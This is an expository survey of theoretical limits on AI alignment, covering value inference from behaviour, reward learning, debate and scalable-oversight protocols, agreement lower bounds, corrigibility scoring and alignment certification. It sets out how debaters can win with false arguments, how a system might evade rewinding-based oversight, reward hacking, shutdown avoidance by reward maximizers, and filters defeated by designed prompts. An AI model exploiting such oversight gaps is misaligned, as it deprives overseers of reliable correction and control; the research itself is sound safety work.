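Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about rewards or planners that observation alone cannot supply. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which states that a person chooses an action with probability proportional to *e*^(β*Q*), where *Q* is the total future reward the action can lead to and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

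This works if people's mistakes are random in this way. Suppose the chess player falls for a certain trap nine times out of ten when the only alternative is a sound move. With β = 1, the model implies that falling into the trap is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to her than the sound move, even though she may never have learned to recognize the trap.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how wrong such assumptions can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The standard models tolerate some errors, but even a small mistake about the discount factor or how the environment responds to actions can cause a very large error in the reward. This matters in practice because most models assume a constant discount rate, while behavioural research suggests that people discount the near future more steeply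 than the distant future.

Weaker assumptions about how an agent behaves are less likely to be wrong, but they let an observer infer less about its values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes only that the agent's average loss from mistakes shrinks to zero as it learns. In general, the observer can then infer the agent's preferred action in each situation but not how it ranks the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that people weigh the benefit of paying attention against its cost, and obtains a set of possible rewards and attention costs instead of a single answer.

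A commenter quoted in *reward learning summary* suggests favouring planners that do well on randomly chosen rewards, since evolution should have selected for them. This would count against the indifferent and anti-rational planners. But a perfect planner does best, so the observer might still conclude that the chess player intended every blunder.

Another way out is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her algorithm would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. The observer must still know what the parts of the algorithm represent. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong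 showed a diagram of an agent in which swapping the labels on the knowledge and preferences boxes would not change how the agent worked.

The observer could also study people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that learn from such cases how goals lead to behaviour. For example, researchers could pay chess players to win and record their mistakes. But someone has to know the goals beforehand, and the players' mistakes have to resemble those they make when pursuing their own goals.

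If the observer asks the player whether she wanted to win, her answer is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes it. A player with a reversed planner would answer "yes" while wanting to lose. The question helps only if the observer assumes that she understands her own wishes and reports them honestly. That is a much smaller assumption than a full theory of human error, but people's reports about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

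Readers of Armstrong's post argued that ordinary facts rule out most absurd rewards. For example, someone who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich presumably did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that these facts exclude many rewards, but thought many harmful ones would remain. He also thought that excluding them all would amount to specifying human values by hand.

### Systems trained on feedback and text

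Besides behaviour and simplicity, AI companies commonly use comparisons. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict their choices. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses this kind of comparison between sequences of actions. If people's errors follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, unlimited comparisons of sequences of every length determine the reward for everything that can happen. People who never made mistakes would reveal less, because their choices would show only which sequence is better, not by how much.

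The size of each difference in reward comes entirely from the assumed pattern of errors. Suppose raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the model assigns the wrong answer a reward one point higher. The theorem applies here too, because the same data fit both raters who like confidence and raters who want the truth but are easily misled. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves that a reward model can, under certain conditions, separate the features that determine the reward from irrelevant ones. One condition is that the irrelevant features have no influence of their own on the reward. If confidence sways raters in every setting, it counts as a relevant feature.

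A reward learned in one setting may also fail in another. Suppose that in training an action leads to outcomes X and Y equally often and is worth 5 points on average. X could be worth 0 points and Y 10, or the reverse. If X happens 90% of the time after deployment, the action is worth 1 point in the first case and 9 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that data showing only such averages leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. However, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that training in sufficiently varied environments guarantees successful transfer, even when it does not identify the reward completely.

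Human writing helps in a different way because it is full of judgements about goals and mistakes. A commentator who writes that a chess player blundered assumes that she wanted to win. A system that learns to predict such commentary can learn how people make these judgements. The theorem still applies in principle, since writing is behaviour and reversed goals with a reversed planner would produce the same text. But developers can decide to accept people's usual judgements and train a system to act on them. That decision is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one. In 2020, Armstrong similarly suggested that a small set of starting assumptions might make all psychology research usable.

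The theorem therefore rules out very little of what developers now do. But it shows that greater capability cannot replace the missing assumption, because the observer in the theorem already has the complete policy and unlimited computing power. In the hard case, developers would also have to rely on ordinary human judgements in situations that no one has written about.

The same ambiguity arises when people try to infer an AI system's goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates what language models prefer from their choices in games, and notes that an action's value depends on how far ahead the model plans and what it expects its partner to do. A harmful choice in a safety test could come from a harmful goal or from poor planning, and we can't tell which from the choice alone.

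## AI debate with human judgement as an oracle

An observer cannot work out what people want just by watching them, but developers can also ask people to judge an AI system's work. For work that is too long or complicated for anyone to judge as a whole, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about it until their disagreement comes down to one point that a person can settle. The paper supports this idea with a theorem from complexity theory. Whether such theorems still apply when the judge is a person and not a formula depends on whether their proofs relativize.

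### One line of argument

Both systems see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards each system for winning. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system, Alice, might answer Alaska, and the other, Bob, might answer Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full answer would compare every destination and consider every objection, but the debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where a novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can count the score once two professionals have finished the game.

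Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which "AI safety via debate" treats as a question for experiments. In the paper's small test, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two systems competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal.

### How optimal play reaches PSPACE

The theorem replaces the judge with a polynomial-time program. On its own, the program can decide problems in P. If Alice may give it one statement, it can decide problems in NP, because her statement can serve as the short proof. If Bob may then reply, Alice can win when *there is* a statement that the program accepts *for every* reply. With polynomially many turns, debate can decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, which is the standard PSPACE-complete problem. Alice chooses values for the "there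 is" variables and Bob for the "for every" variables, so with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the formula is true.

Counting primes shows how a long calculation shrinks to one step. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says that 0–7 contains four primes, which is true, and that 8–15 contains three, which is false. Bob picks 8–15.
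2. She claims one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15. Bob picks 12–15.
3. She claims one in 12–13 and one in 14–15. Bob picks 14–15.
4. She claims that 15 is prime. The judge checks this one number, finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and declares Bob the winner.

A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers would take 100 rounds. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy because they don't expect practical training methods to produce systems that can solve every problem in PSPACE.

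### A judge without a formula

The protocol behind IP = PSPACE needs only one untrusted prover, but it can't replace the second debater when the calculation relies on human judgement. The checker's last step evaluates a polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. If the calculation includes the question "Is this contract clause fair?", a person can't give the answer at the point 6, because people can only judge actual clauses.

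*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, so neither IP = PSPACE nor the PCP theorem is guaranteed to hold. An efficient protocol by Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum for checking long computations depends on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't carry over either. Debate does carry over, because the players choose the same values as before and the judge only has to evaluate the formula on actual strings of 0s and 1s, querying the oracle when needed.

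The 2018 theorem had a practical weakness, because the honest debater might need unlimited computing power. The 2023 protocols limit the honest debater to polynomial time, even when the opponent has unlimited power. Suppose a program would settle the question in *T* steps, using queries of length ℓ to human judges. Up to constant factors, the protocols require the following resources:

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's questions to people |
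|---|---|---|---|
| Program uses *S* units of memory | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| With cross-examination | *T* log *T* | ℓ log *T* | Constant |
| With cross-examination, where opinions vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + ℓ log *T* | *K*² |

In the first protocol, Alice states what the program's memory contains halfway through, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains. Cross-examination lets the participants question separate copies of a debater that cannot see each other's conversations. In this version, Alice writes out the entire run, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs to ask people no more questions for a run of a million steps than for a run of a thousand.

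The debaters also consult the oracle, but during training they do this by predicting what people would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves a related result about how much the judge must read. Any problem that an efficient debate can decide can be decided by a debate in which the judge reads at most a constant times log *n* bits of the transcript, where *n* is the input length.

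The last row of the table allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study because she estimates that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%.

*K* measures how strongly the final answer depends on small changes in such percentages. A program that asks 100 questions and accepts only if every answer is yes is very sensitive. If the chance of a yes falls from 100% to 99% on each question, the chance of acceptance falls from 100% to 37%. Here *K* is about 100, so *K*² is 10,000, far more than the 100 questions the debate was supposed to avoid. Even for *K* = 1, the judge in the published protocol must collect about 20 million opinions on the disputed step. The theorem describes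 how the required resources grow, and does not provide a practical procedure.

These protocols also apply only to work that people could check in full, given enough time, and Alice has to write all of it out.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The recursive debates of 2018 avoid that burden because Alice expands only the part that Bob disputes. But they fail when Bob cannot tell which part to dispute. This had already happened in experiments when Beth Barnes described it in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

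Let *x* be the product of two secret primes of 1,024 bits each. Both debaters know from a fast test that *x* is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and no polynomial-time method of finding them is known for ordinary computers. Alice claims that *x* is prime because nothing between 2 and √*x* divides it. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. To find the flaw by guessing as the range is repeatedly halved, he has to be right about 1,000 times in a row. Alice can make this argument without knowing where the flaw is.

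In the 2018 theorem, Bob always picks the false half because he has unlimited computing power. When both debaters are limited to polynomial time, Alice can produce this argument easily, but refuting it is as hard as factoring *x*. She can therefore win with an answer that both of them know is false. Like the natural proofs barrier, this example depends on an unproved assumption about hardness. It also concerns only one kind of protocol, since under the 2023 rules Alice would have to write out more divisions than any computer could perform.

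### Probabilities instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She is rewarded for correctly identifying an error and its direction, and the reward is larger for larger errors. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

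Suppose Alice divides a false claim into eight subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 1/8 chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true subclaim, so Bob's estimate will be off by only 1/8. If she divides that subclaim in the same way, his error falls to about 1/64, so she gains very little.

The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. It starts with all combinations of answers equally likely. Whenever one of Alice's possible strategies can detect a difference from the truth, the proof adjusts the probabilities to reduce it, and only a limited number of adjustments are necessary. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it uses the true answers, but it proves that a suitable strategy for Bob exists and is not much more complex than Alice's. The size of that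 strategy grows as 2³ᑫ for *q* subclaims. This factor is about 17 million for eight subclaims, so each step can have only a few subclaims.

An honest Alice needs another assumption, called stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance. Suppose a conclusion follows if most of 99 scientific papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the conclusion, one error can overturn the majority, so ρ is 50.

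Bob can defeat false claims without this assumption, so stability affects how useful the protocol is but not how safe. A true claim will lose if Alice knows only unstable arguments for it. Mathematical proofs are unstable because one wrong step can ruin them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean. Their original definition of stability contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version includes their correction.

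### A lower bound for debate

The corrected theorem still guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations. In its protocol, Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them, and she loses if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate repeats on that subclaim. If her conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim, even though he doesn't know which ones are false. After *d* levels, a person judges the one remaining claim, and Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ if her original conclusion was false.

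Suppose an argument has three levels, and every claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims with the same two-thirds split as before. Checking everything would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. Since ρ³ is about 59, roughly 134 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 90% probability, and each debate needs only one judgement.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions. For any checker that asks *m* questions, there is a set of answers that would reverse the final verdict if they changed, but that the checker looks at with probability at most *m*/ρᵈ. A second person could give the opposite answers on exactly that set and agree with the first person on everything else. The correct verdicts for the two people would differ, but the checker would receive the same answers from both unless it asked about something in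 that set. To be right at least 90% of the time for each person, it must ask at least 0.8ρᵈ questions, or 47 in the example.

This count includes the honest debater's questions as well as the judge's. So the 2023 protocols can still settle the example with a constant number of real human answers, but their debaters would have to work through all 970,299 questions. The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom of the argument are all different.

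### Oversight without an honest opponent

Every debate protocol needs one side to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (*How to Avoid Debate*, 2026) object that this may be unrealistic and look for protocols with a single untrusted system. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, 2024) had already proved that no such protocol can efficiently check every computation that queries a random oracle, even if it only has to resist cheaters with limited computing power. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers, the checker has to verify each one.

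Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore consider robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers change. Their basic approach is to have the system commit to a list of all the oracle answers it used. The rest of the calculation then needs no oracle, so ordinary interactive proofs can check it. The judge tests a random sample of the listed answers. If the result stays correct with up to 1% of the answers wrong, a false result requires more than 1% to be wrong, and 300 random checks will find at least one wrong answer with a probability of about 95%. They also give a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, which supplies the values needed in the last step of the IP = PSPACE protocol.

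*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the robust version more efficient by restoring the AI system to a saved state between questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to earlier ones. In a test with a digit classifier as the oracle, the judge needed a median of about 76 queries, although the largest computation contained 67 million queries. The guarantee fails if the system can store information somewhere that rewinding doesn't erase. The method uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider safer now that AI is challenging hardness assumptions.

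### What the oracle leaves out

All of these theorems assume that the oracle's answers are correct. However, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) notes that both Anthropic's research agenda and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identify systematic human error as a weak point. If most people make the same mistake about a subclaim, even a perfect debate will lead to the wrong conclusion.

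Developers may also want to use AI judges to save human time. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges correct themselves, but not weaker AI models. Judges who began with less confidence gained more. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions another part of the theoretical model. It argues that an AI system's advantage over people may come less from faster computation than from knowing facts about the world that people haven't learned, so a theory of oversight should be about learning.

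### A barrier and a design rule

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute say that a theorem about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativizes, meaning that it stays true whatever oracle the computers can consult. In 1975, researchers used oracles only to test proofs, since real computers have none. In AI oversight, the oracle represents the people who judge the work, so developers cannot rely on a theorem that fails when oracles are added.

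The results of Barbara and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are true barriers for oversight methods that use human judgement only by asking questions. The first shows that no efficient protocol with a single untrusted system can work for every computation and every possible judge. The second puts a lower limit on the work required for debates about fragile arguments. The second result's substitute model is the imaginary second person, whose judgements differ from the first person's only on questions the checker seldom asks. Both results still allow for arguments that can tolerate some errors, so neither shows that oversight must fail in the hard case. So far they have been most useful as a guide to design, because they show why a protocol needs a second debater, a stable argument or a robust computation.

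A method could also get past these barriers by using some structure in human judgement. Li and colleagues doubt that the methods behind IP = PSPACE can do this, because they would require reading the "code" of human judgement. Developers have the code of reward models, which predict human verdicts, so those methods could in principle check a calculation that consults a reward model. But the check would confirm only what the model predicts people would say, and a capable system might have learned where those predictions are wrong.

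## Lower bounds on agreement and on certifying a system as aligned

The limits on debate concern how many questions it takes to settle one dispute, while Nayebi's lower bounds are on the communication needed to agree on a whole set of goals. Other researchers have asked how hard it is to check afterwards that a system is aligned. Some present their theorems as limits on alignment itself, so the theorems' assumptions matter a great deal.

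### Agreement as a communication problem

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among *N* agents, some human and some AI, about *M* objectives such as honesty or privacy. For each objective, a function *f* gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. There are *D* possible states. Each agent starts with its own beliefs about which state is the real one, and with some private information. The agents exchange messages, rule out states and update the scores they expect. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

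Pr(|Eᵢ[*f*] − Eₖ[*f*]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Here Eᵢ[*f*] is the score that agent *i* expects after the last message, ε is the largest acceptable difference, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. The agents are rational and cooperative, and they have unlimited computing power. Nayebi proved that, for some functions and starting beliefs, they must still exchange on the order of

*M* *N*² log(1/ε)

bits, whatever protocol they use.

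A two-person example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose Alice knows a plan's score *x*, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and Bob knows nothing about it. If Alice sends *t* bits, Bob can end up with at most 2ᵗ different estimates. Each estimate is within ε of a range of scores at most 2ε wide, and together these ranges must cover at least 1 − δ of the possible scores. So *t* must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, this is log₂ 45, or about 5.5, so Alice must send at least six bits. Making ε a hundred times smaller raises the minimum only to 13 bits.

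Unrelated objectives need separate messages, which explains the factor *M*. The factor *N*² is less well supported. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, derives it by adding up a separate cost for every pair of agents. But one agent could often collect everyone's information and send out a summary, which takes a number of messages proportional to *N*. Developers also have little need for AI systems to agree with each other, as long as each system agrees with people.

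Even with the square, the bound is modest for ordinary numbers. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so at 5.5 bits per pair, 100 objectives require about 25,000 bits, roughly a page of text. Nayebi's conclusion that encoding "all human values" is intractable depends on the number of objectives, *M*, being enormous. If a world is described by 100 yes-or-no facts and each of its states needs its own objective, *M* is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The theorem does not show that human values require that many objectives, and if a few thousand principles settle most cases, the bound is no obstacle.

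Nayebi also gives a protocol that always reaches agreement, after a number of messages on the order of

*MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

He describes the upper and lower bounds as matching closely up to polynomial terms, but those terms can be large. For the ten agents and 100 objectives, the second term alone is about 10¹⁹.

### Large worlds and rare events

For a narrower class of protocols, the lower bound also grows with the number of states, *D*. In these protocols, each bit of a message can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first settle on shared starting beliefs in a prescribed way. The bound becomes *MN*²(*D*ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. Thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states, so with ν = 0.1 each pair of agents must exchange at least on the order of 100 million bits per objective.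 A protocol outside this class might need far fewer.

Agents with limited computing power have further difficulties. For two such agents who already share their starting beliefs, Nayebi calculates an upper bound of around 10 to the power 10¹³ steps for one protocol, even with ε and δ as loose as ½. This does not show that agreement has to take that many steps.

Nayebi's lower bound for limited agents applies when they learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. To discover a disagreement about an event with probability ν, they need on the order of 1/ν samples, which is a million for a one-in-a-million event. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits gaps between its score and the real aim, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough world. But testers can deliberately search for dangerous cases instead of sampling at random, and he recommends that they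 do.

The paper presents several alignment techniques as special cases of the model, including debate, training on human ratings (where each rating is a message) and iterated amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by delegating parts of them to AI assistants. The general bound applies to these techniques only when they are used to reach agreement on all *M* objectives. A debate about one question has one objective, so the bound hardly restricts it. Agreement is also an imperfect stand-in for alignment, because agents can agree and all be wrong, and a system that asks permission before acting may not need to share people's expectations.

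### Corrigibility as a smaller target

Nayebi tries to get around the bound by aiming for fewer objectives. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes five objectives intended to make a system corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares and colleagues defined corrigibility in 2015 by five requirements: the system shuts down when asked, does not interfere with the off switch, does not try to get itself switched off, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

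A system that maximizes an ordinary reward can easily violate these. If it earns reward only while it is running, its best policy is to avoid shutdown. Nayebi instead scores the system on five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task.

Suppose these have weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, task scores lie between −1 and 1, and any irreversible effect brings at least half the maximum penalty. These numbers satisfy the theorem's conditions. If the system acts without approval, it loses 20 points, because its first score falls from +10 to −10. It could gain at most 19 points in return: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task. It therefore waits. Nayebi stresses the separation into five scores, but they still add up to a single weighted total, and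 the system waits because waiting itself adds points to that total.

The guarantee tolerates small errors. With these weights, the probability of a failure in one round is at most 3.2 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error). If both errors are 0.01 points, the limit is 16%. But the scoring error has to be this small for every possible course of events, including those in which people cannot tell whether the system is being truthful. For those cases, developers would still need a way to measure truthfulness that works beyond their own understanding.

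Nayebi extends the theorem to many rounds under a stricter condition. Each safety margin must exceed a quantity that grows with the sum of all the weights and with how much the system values the future. The margin against irreversible effects is always smaller than the fourth weight, while the sum of the weights is more than four times that weight. Given these bounds, the extension covers only extremely short-sighted systems, which value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before.

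### Rice's theorem and the usual reply

An attacker might also alter a corrigible system, and developers would then have to check whether an unfamiliar program is safe. Nayebi proves that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program *P*, one can build an agent that runs *P* and misbehaves only if *P* halts. The agent is safe exactly when *P* never halts, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

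Rice's theorem (1953) generalizes this argument. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem states that, for any non-trivial semantic property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it. "Never outputs instructions for making a nerve agent" is one such property.

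The standard reply is that nobody needs a checker for every program. Programmers can prove that a particular sorting program puts every list in order, and they can write programs in ways that make such proofs easier. Developers could likewise build AI systems to be verifiable and refuse to use any system without a proof of safety. They would reject some harmless systems, but Rice's theorem does not rule out this approach. Nayebi lists this option and thinks people are unlikely to accept such a restriction. Large neural networks are also currently poor candidates for this approach, because training produces billions of numbers and no proof.

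Another option is to check only a limited number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomized test can then decide in polynomial time whether the chance of a violation is exactly zero. This seems too strong, because such a test would also solve 3SAT. An agent could choose random values for a formula's variables and misbehave only if they satisfied the formula. Its chance of misbehaving would then be zero exactly when the formula had no solution. Ordinary sampling can show that violations are rare, but it cannot distinguish a chance of zero from a chance of one in 2¹⁰⁰.

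### The certification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines Rice's theorem with the limits of testing. The paper considers three properties that a certification procedure should have:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system.
- Tractability: it finishes in time polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal argues that no procedure can have all three if alignment means good behaviour on an unlimited range of inputs.

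The first of two theorems is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable. For systems that can run any program, this follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal acknowledges that language models with fixed limits on their input and numerical precision are not such systems. For them, the paper relies on a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so this part of the theorem assumes that P ≠ NP.

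The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because it can test only a limited number of inputs. Agarwal's example is a system that takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. A sound procedure that runs only these nine tests must reject both, although the first is aligned. In general, *n* tests leave a gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide, and the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems could be in the middle of it.

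This proof depends on an unstated restriction, that the procedure judges a system only by its outputs, on tests chosen without knowing where the danger lies. Without it, a single test at 0.05 would separate the two systems, since only the first outputs 1 there. Agarwal's definition also gives the procedure the system itself as input, so it could read θ. For procedures that meet the restriction, the proof is a barrier, with the misaligned twin as the substitute model. Testers of language models are often limited to such procedures, but researchers who examine a network's weights are not. Agarwal claims that the second theorem would still hold if P = NP. It might not hold for a procedure that reads the weights, because P = NP would make the properties that Katz and colleagues studied quick to check.

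Any two of the three properties are compatible:

| Properties kept | Example | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Exact solvers for small networks | Running time can be exponential |
| Sound and tractable | Bounds on a network's output over a limited range of inputs | Some safe systems get no certificate |
| Complete and tractable | A pass mark on a test or a learned reward | Misaligned systems can pass |

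Agarwal places current methods, such as safety benchmarks and training on human ratings, in the last row. An aligned system could still score badly on a flawed test, so these methods are complete only in the sense that every system that reaches the pass mark passes.

To illustrate the middle row, Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both its inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast method called interval bound propagation then calculated a guaranteed minimum for the output. The method works through the network layer by layer and keeps only the range of each value, which loses information. For example, if *x* lies between 0.5 and 1, it may give *x* − *x* a range from −0.5 to 0.5, although the answer is always 0. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of this region but failed at 64% and above. For the whole region, the guaranteed minimum was only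 0.0002. But the network was correct at only 95% of the points on a test grid, so its output might really fall below 0.5 somewhere in the region, which would make a certificate for the whole region false.

### Checking "The Alignment Trap"

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes much stronger claims. It argues from five "pillars of impossibility" that machine learning cannot produce safe, highly capable AI. If its theorems applied to trained systems, they would rule out nearly all current work on alignment.

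Yao's argument relies partly on the claim that safe networks have measure zero, meaning that a network with randomly chosen weights has no chance of being safe. Yao gives each network a safety margin that changes continuously with its weights, and calls the network safe if the margin is at least ε. Yao then claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can always push a safe network's margin below ε, but this can be true only when the margin is exactly ε. For example, if ε is 0.1, a network's margin is 0.5, and changing the weights by some distance reduces the margin by at most that distance, then every network within a distance of 0.4 is also safe. These networks fill a region with positive volume, so the set of safe networks does not have measure zero.

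Yao's own experiment gives little support to the claim. Of 50,000 random simple linear policies, 186 (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen limit of 1%. Training also doesn't choose weights at random. A random network almost never recognizes handwritten digits, but training readily produces networks that do. Two further arguments, that a training path would miss the safe networks and that no finite amount of data could lead to one, assume that safe networks are as rare as claimed.

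A simple counterexample disproves another of Yao's theorems, that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. A technique that replaces every system with one that always gives the same harmless output makes them all safe by Yao's definition, though useless.

The argument about checking is sounder. Yao takes a logical formula with *m* variables and builds a policy that acts safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. The policy is completely safe exactly when the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Unless P = NP, no fast procedure can decide this for every formula, so none can check every policy. But Yao does not show that training produces policies like these.

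The theorem also covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao wants at most one error in a billion, which is below that threshold only if *m* is 29 or less. A system that small has at most 537 million inputs, and a computer can test them all. Yao writes that sufficiently complex systems fall within the intractable region at one error in a billion, but the threshold falls as *m* grows, so the theorem doesn't cover that error rate for systems with more than 29 variables. With 100 variables, it applies only to error rates below about 10⁻³⁰. For these larger systems, about 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that the error rate on such inputs is below one in a billion.

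Yao answers objections about worst cases by saying that a capable system, like the AI in the vault, will search for them. This argument is about the worst *inputs* to a system, so it is a good reason not to rely on random tests. The hardness theorem is about the worst *systems* a checker might face, and developers would need a separate reason to expect training to produce those. People can build such systems on purpose. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, describe a proof, based on cryptographic assumptions, that an external filter that uses much less compute than the model it guards cannot reliably detect harmful prompts if someone has designed the model and the prompts to evade it. The proof does not apply to a given model that its developers trained honestly.

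## What the cases share and where they differ

Like the barriers for P versus NP, the limits on certifying AI systems apply to a defined family of methods for reaching a stated goal. The table compares the main theorems of both kinds.

| Case | Target | Excluded class | Substitute model or lower bound | Unproved assumption | Known escape | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativization | P = NP, or P ≠ NP | Proofs that hold with any oracle | One oracle that makes P and NP equal, one that separates them | None | Use how machines work inside | Open |
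| Natural proofs | 3SAT needs more than polynomial-size circuits | Proofs that give an easily checked property of many functions | Pseudorandom functions | Strong generators exist | Diagonalization, or a rarer property | Open |
| Algebrization | P = NP, or P ≠ NP | Proofs that add only the low degree of polynomials | Oracles with low-degree extensions | None | Use more than the degree | Open |
| Occurrence obstructions | The permanent needs determinants of more than polynomial size | Proofs by a type of piece found only for the permanent | No such piece exists beyond size *n*²⁵ | None | Other methods | True |
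| Rank methods | Matrix multiplication has an exponent above 2 | Proofs that compare matrix ranks | At most 8 times the tensor's side | None | Show what else a fast algorithm could do | True |
| Averaged Navier–Stokes | Unforced flows stay smooth | Proofs from energy and upper bounds | The averaged equation | None | Finer structure, such as vorticity | False |
| Coppersmith–Winograd tensors | Matrix multiplication has exponent 2 | Algorithms built from these tensors | No exponent below 2.16805 | None | Other tensors | False: it is 9/4 |
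| Paths in linear programming | A strongly polynomial algorithm exists | Following edges, or the central path in straight steps | Programs on which these routes are too long | None | Change the program or leave the path | True |
| Values from behaviour | Infer what a person wants | Methods that use only behaviour and simplicity | People who act the same for other reasons | None | Assumptions about people's mistakes | Limit stands |
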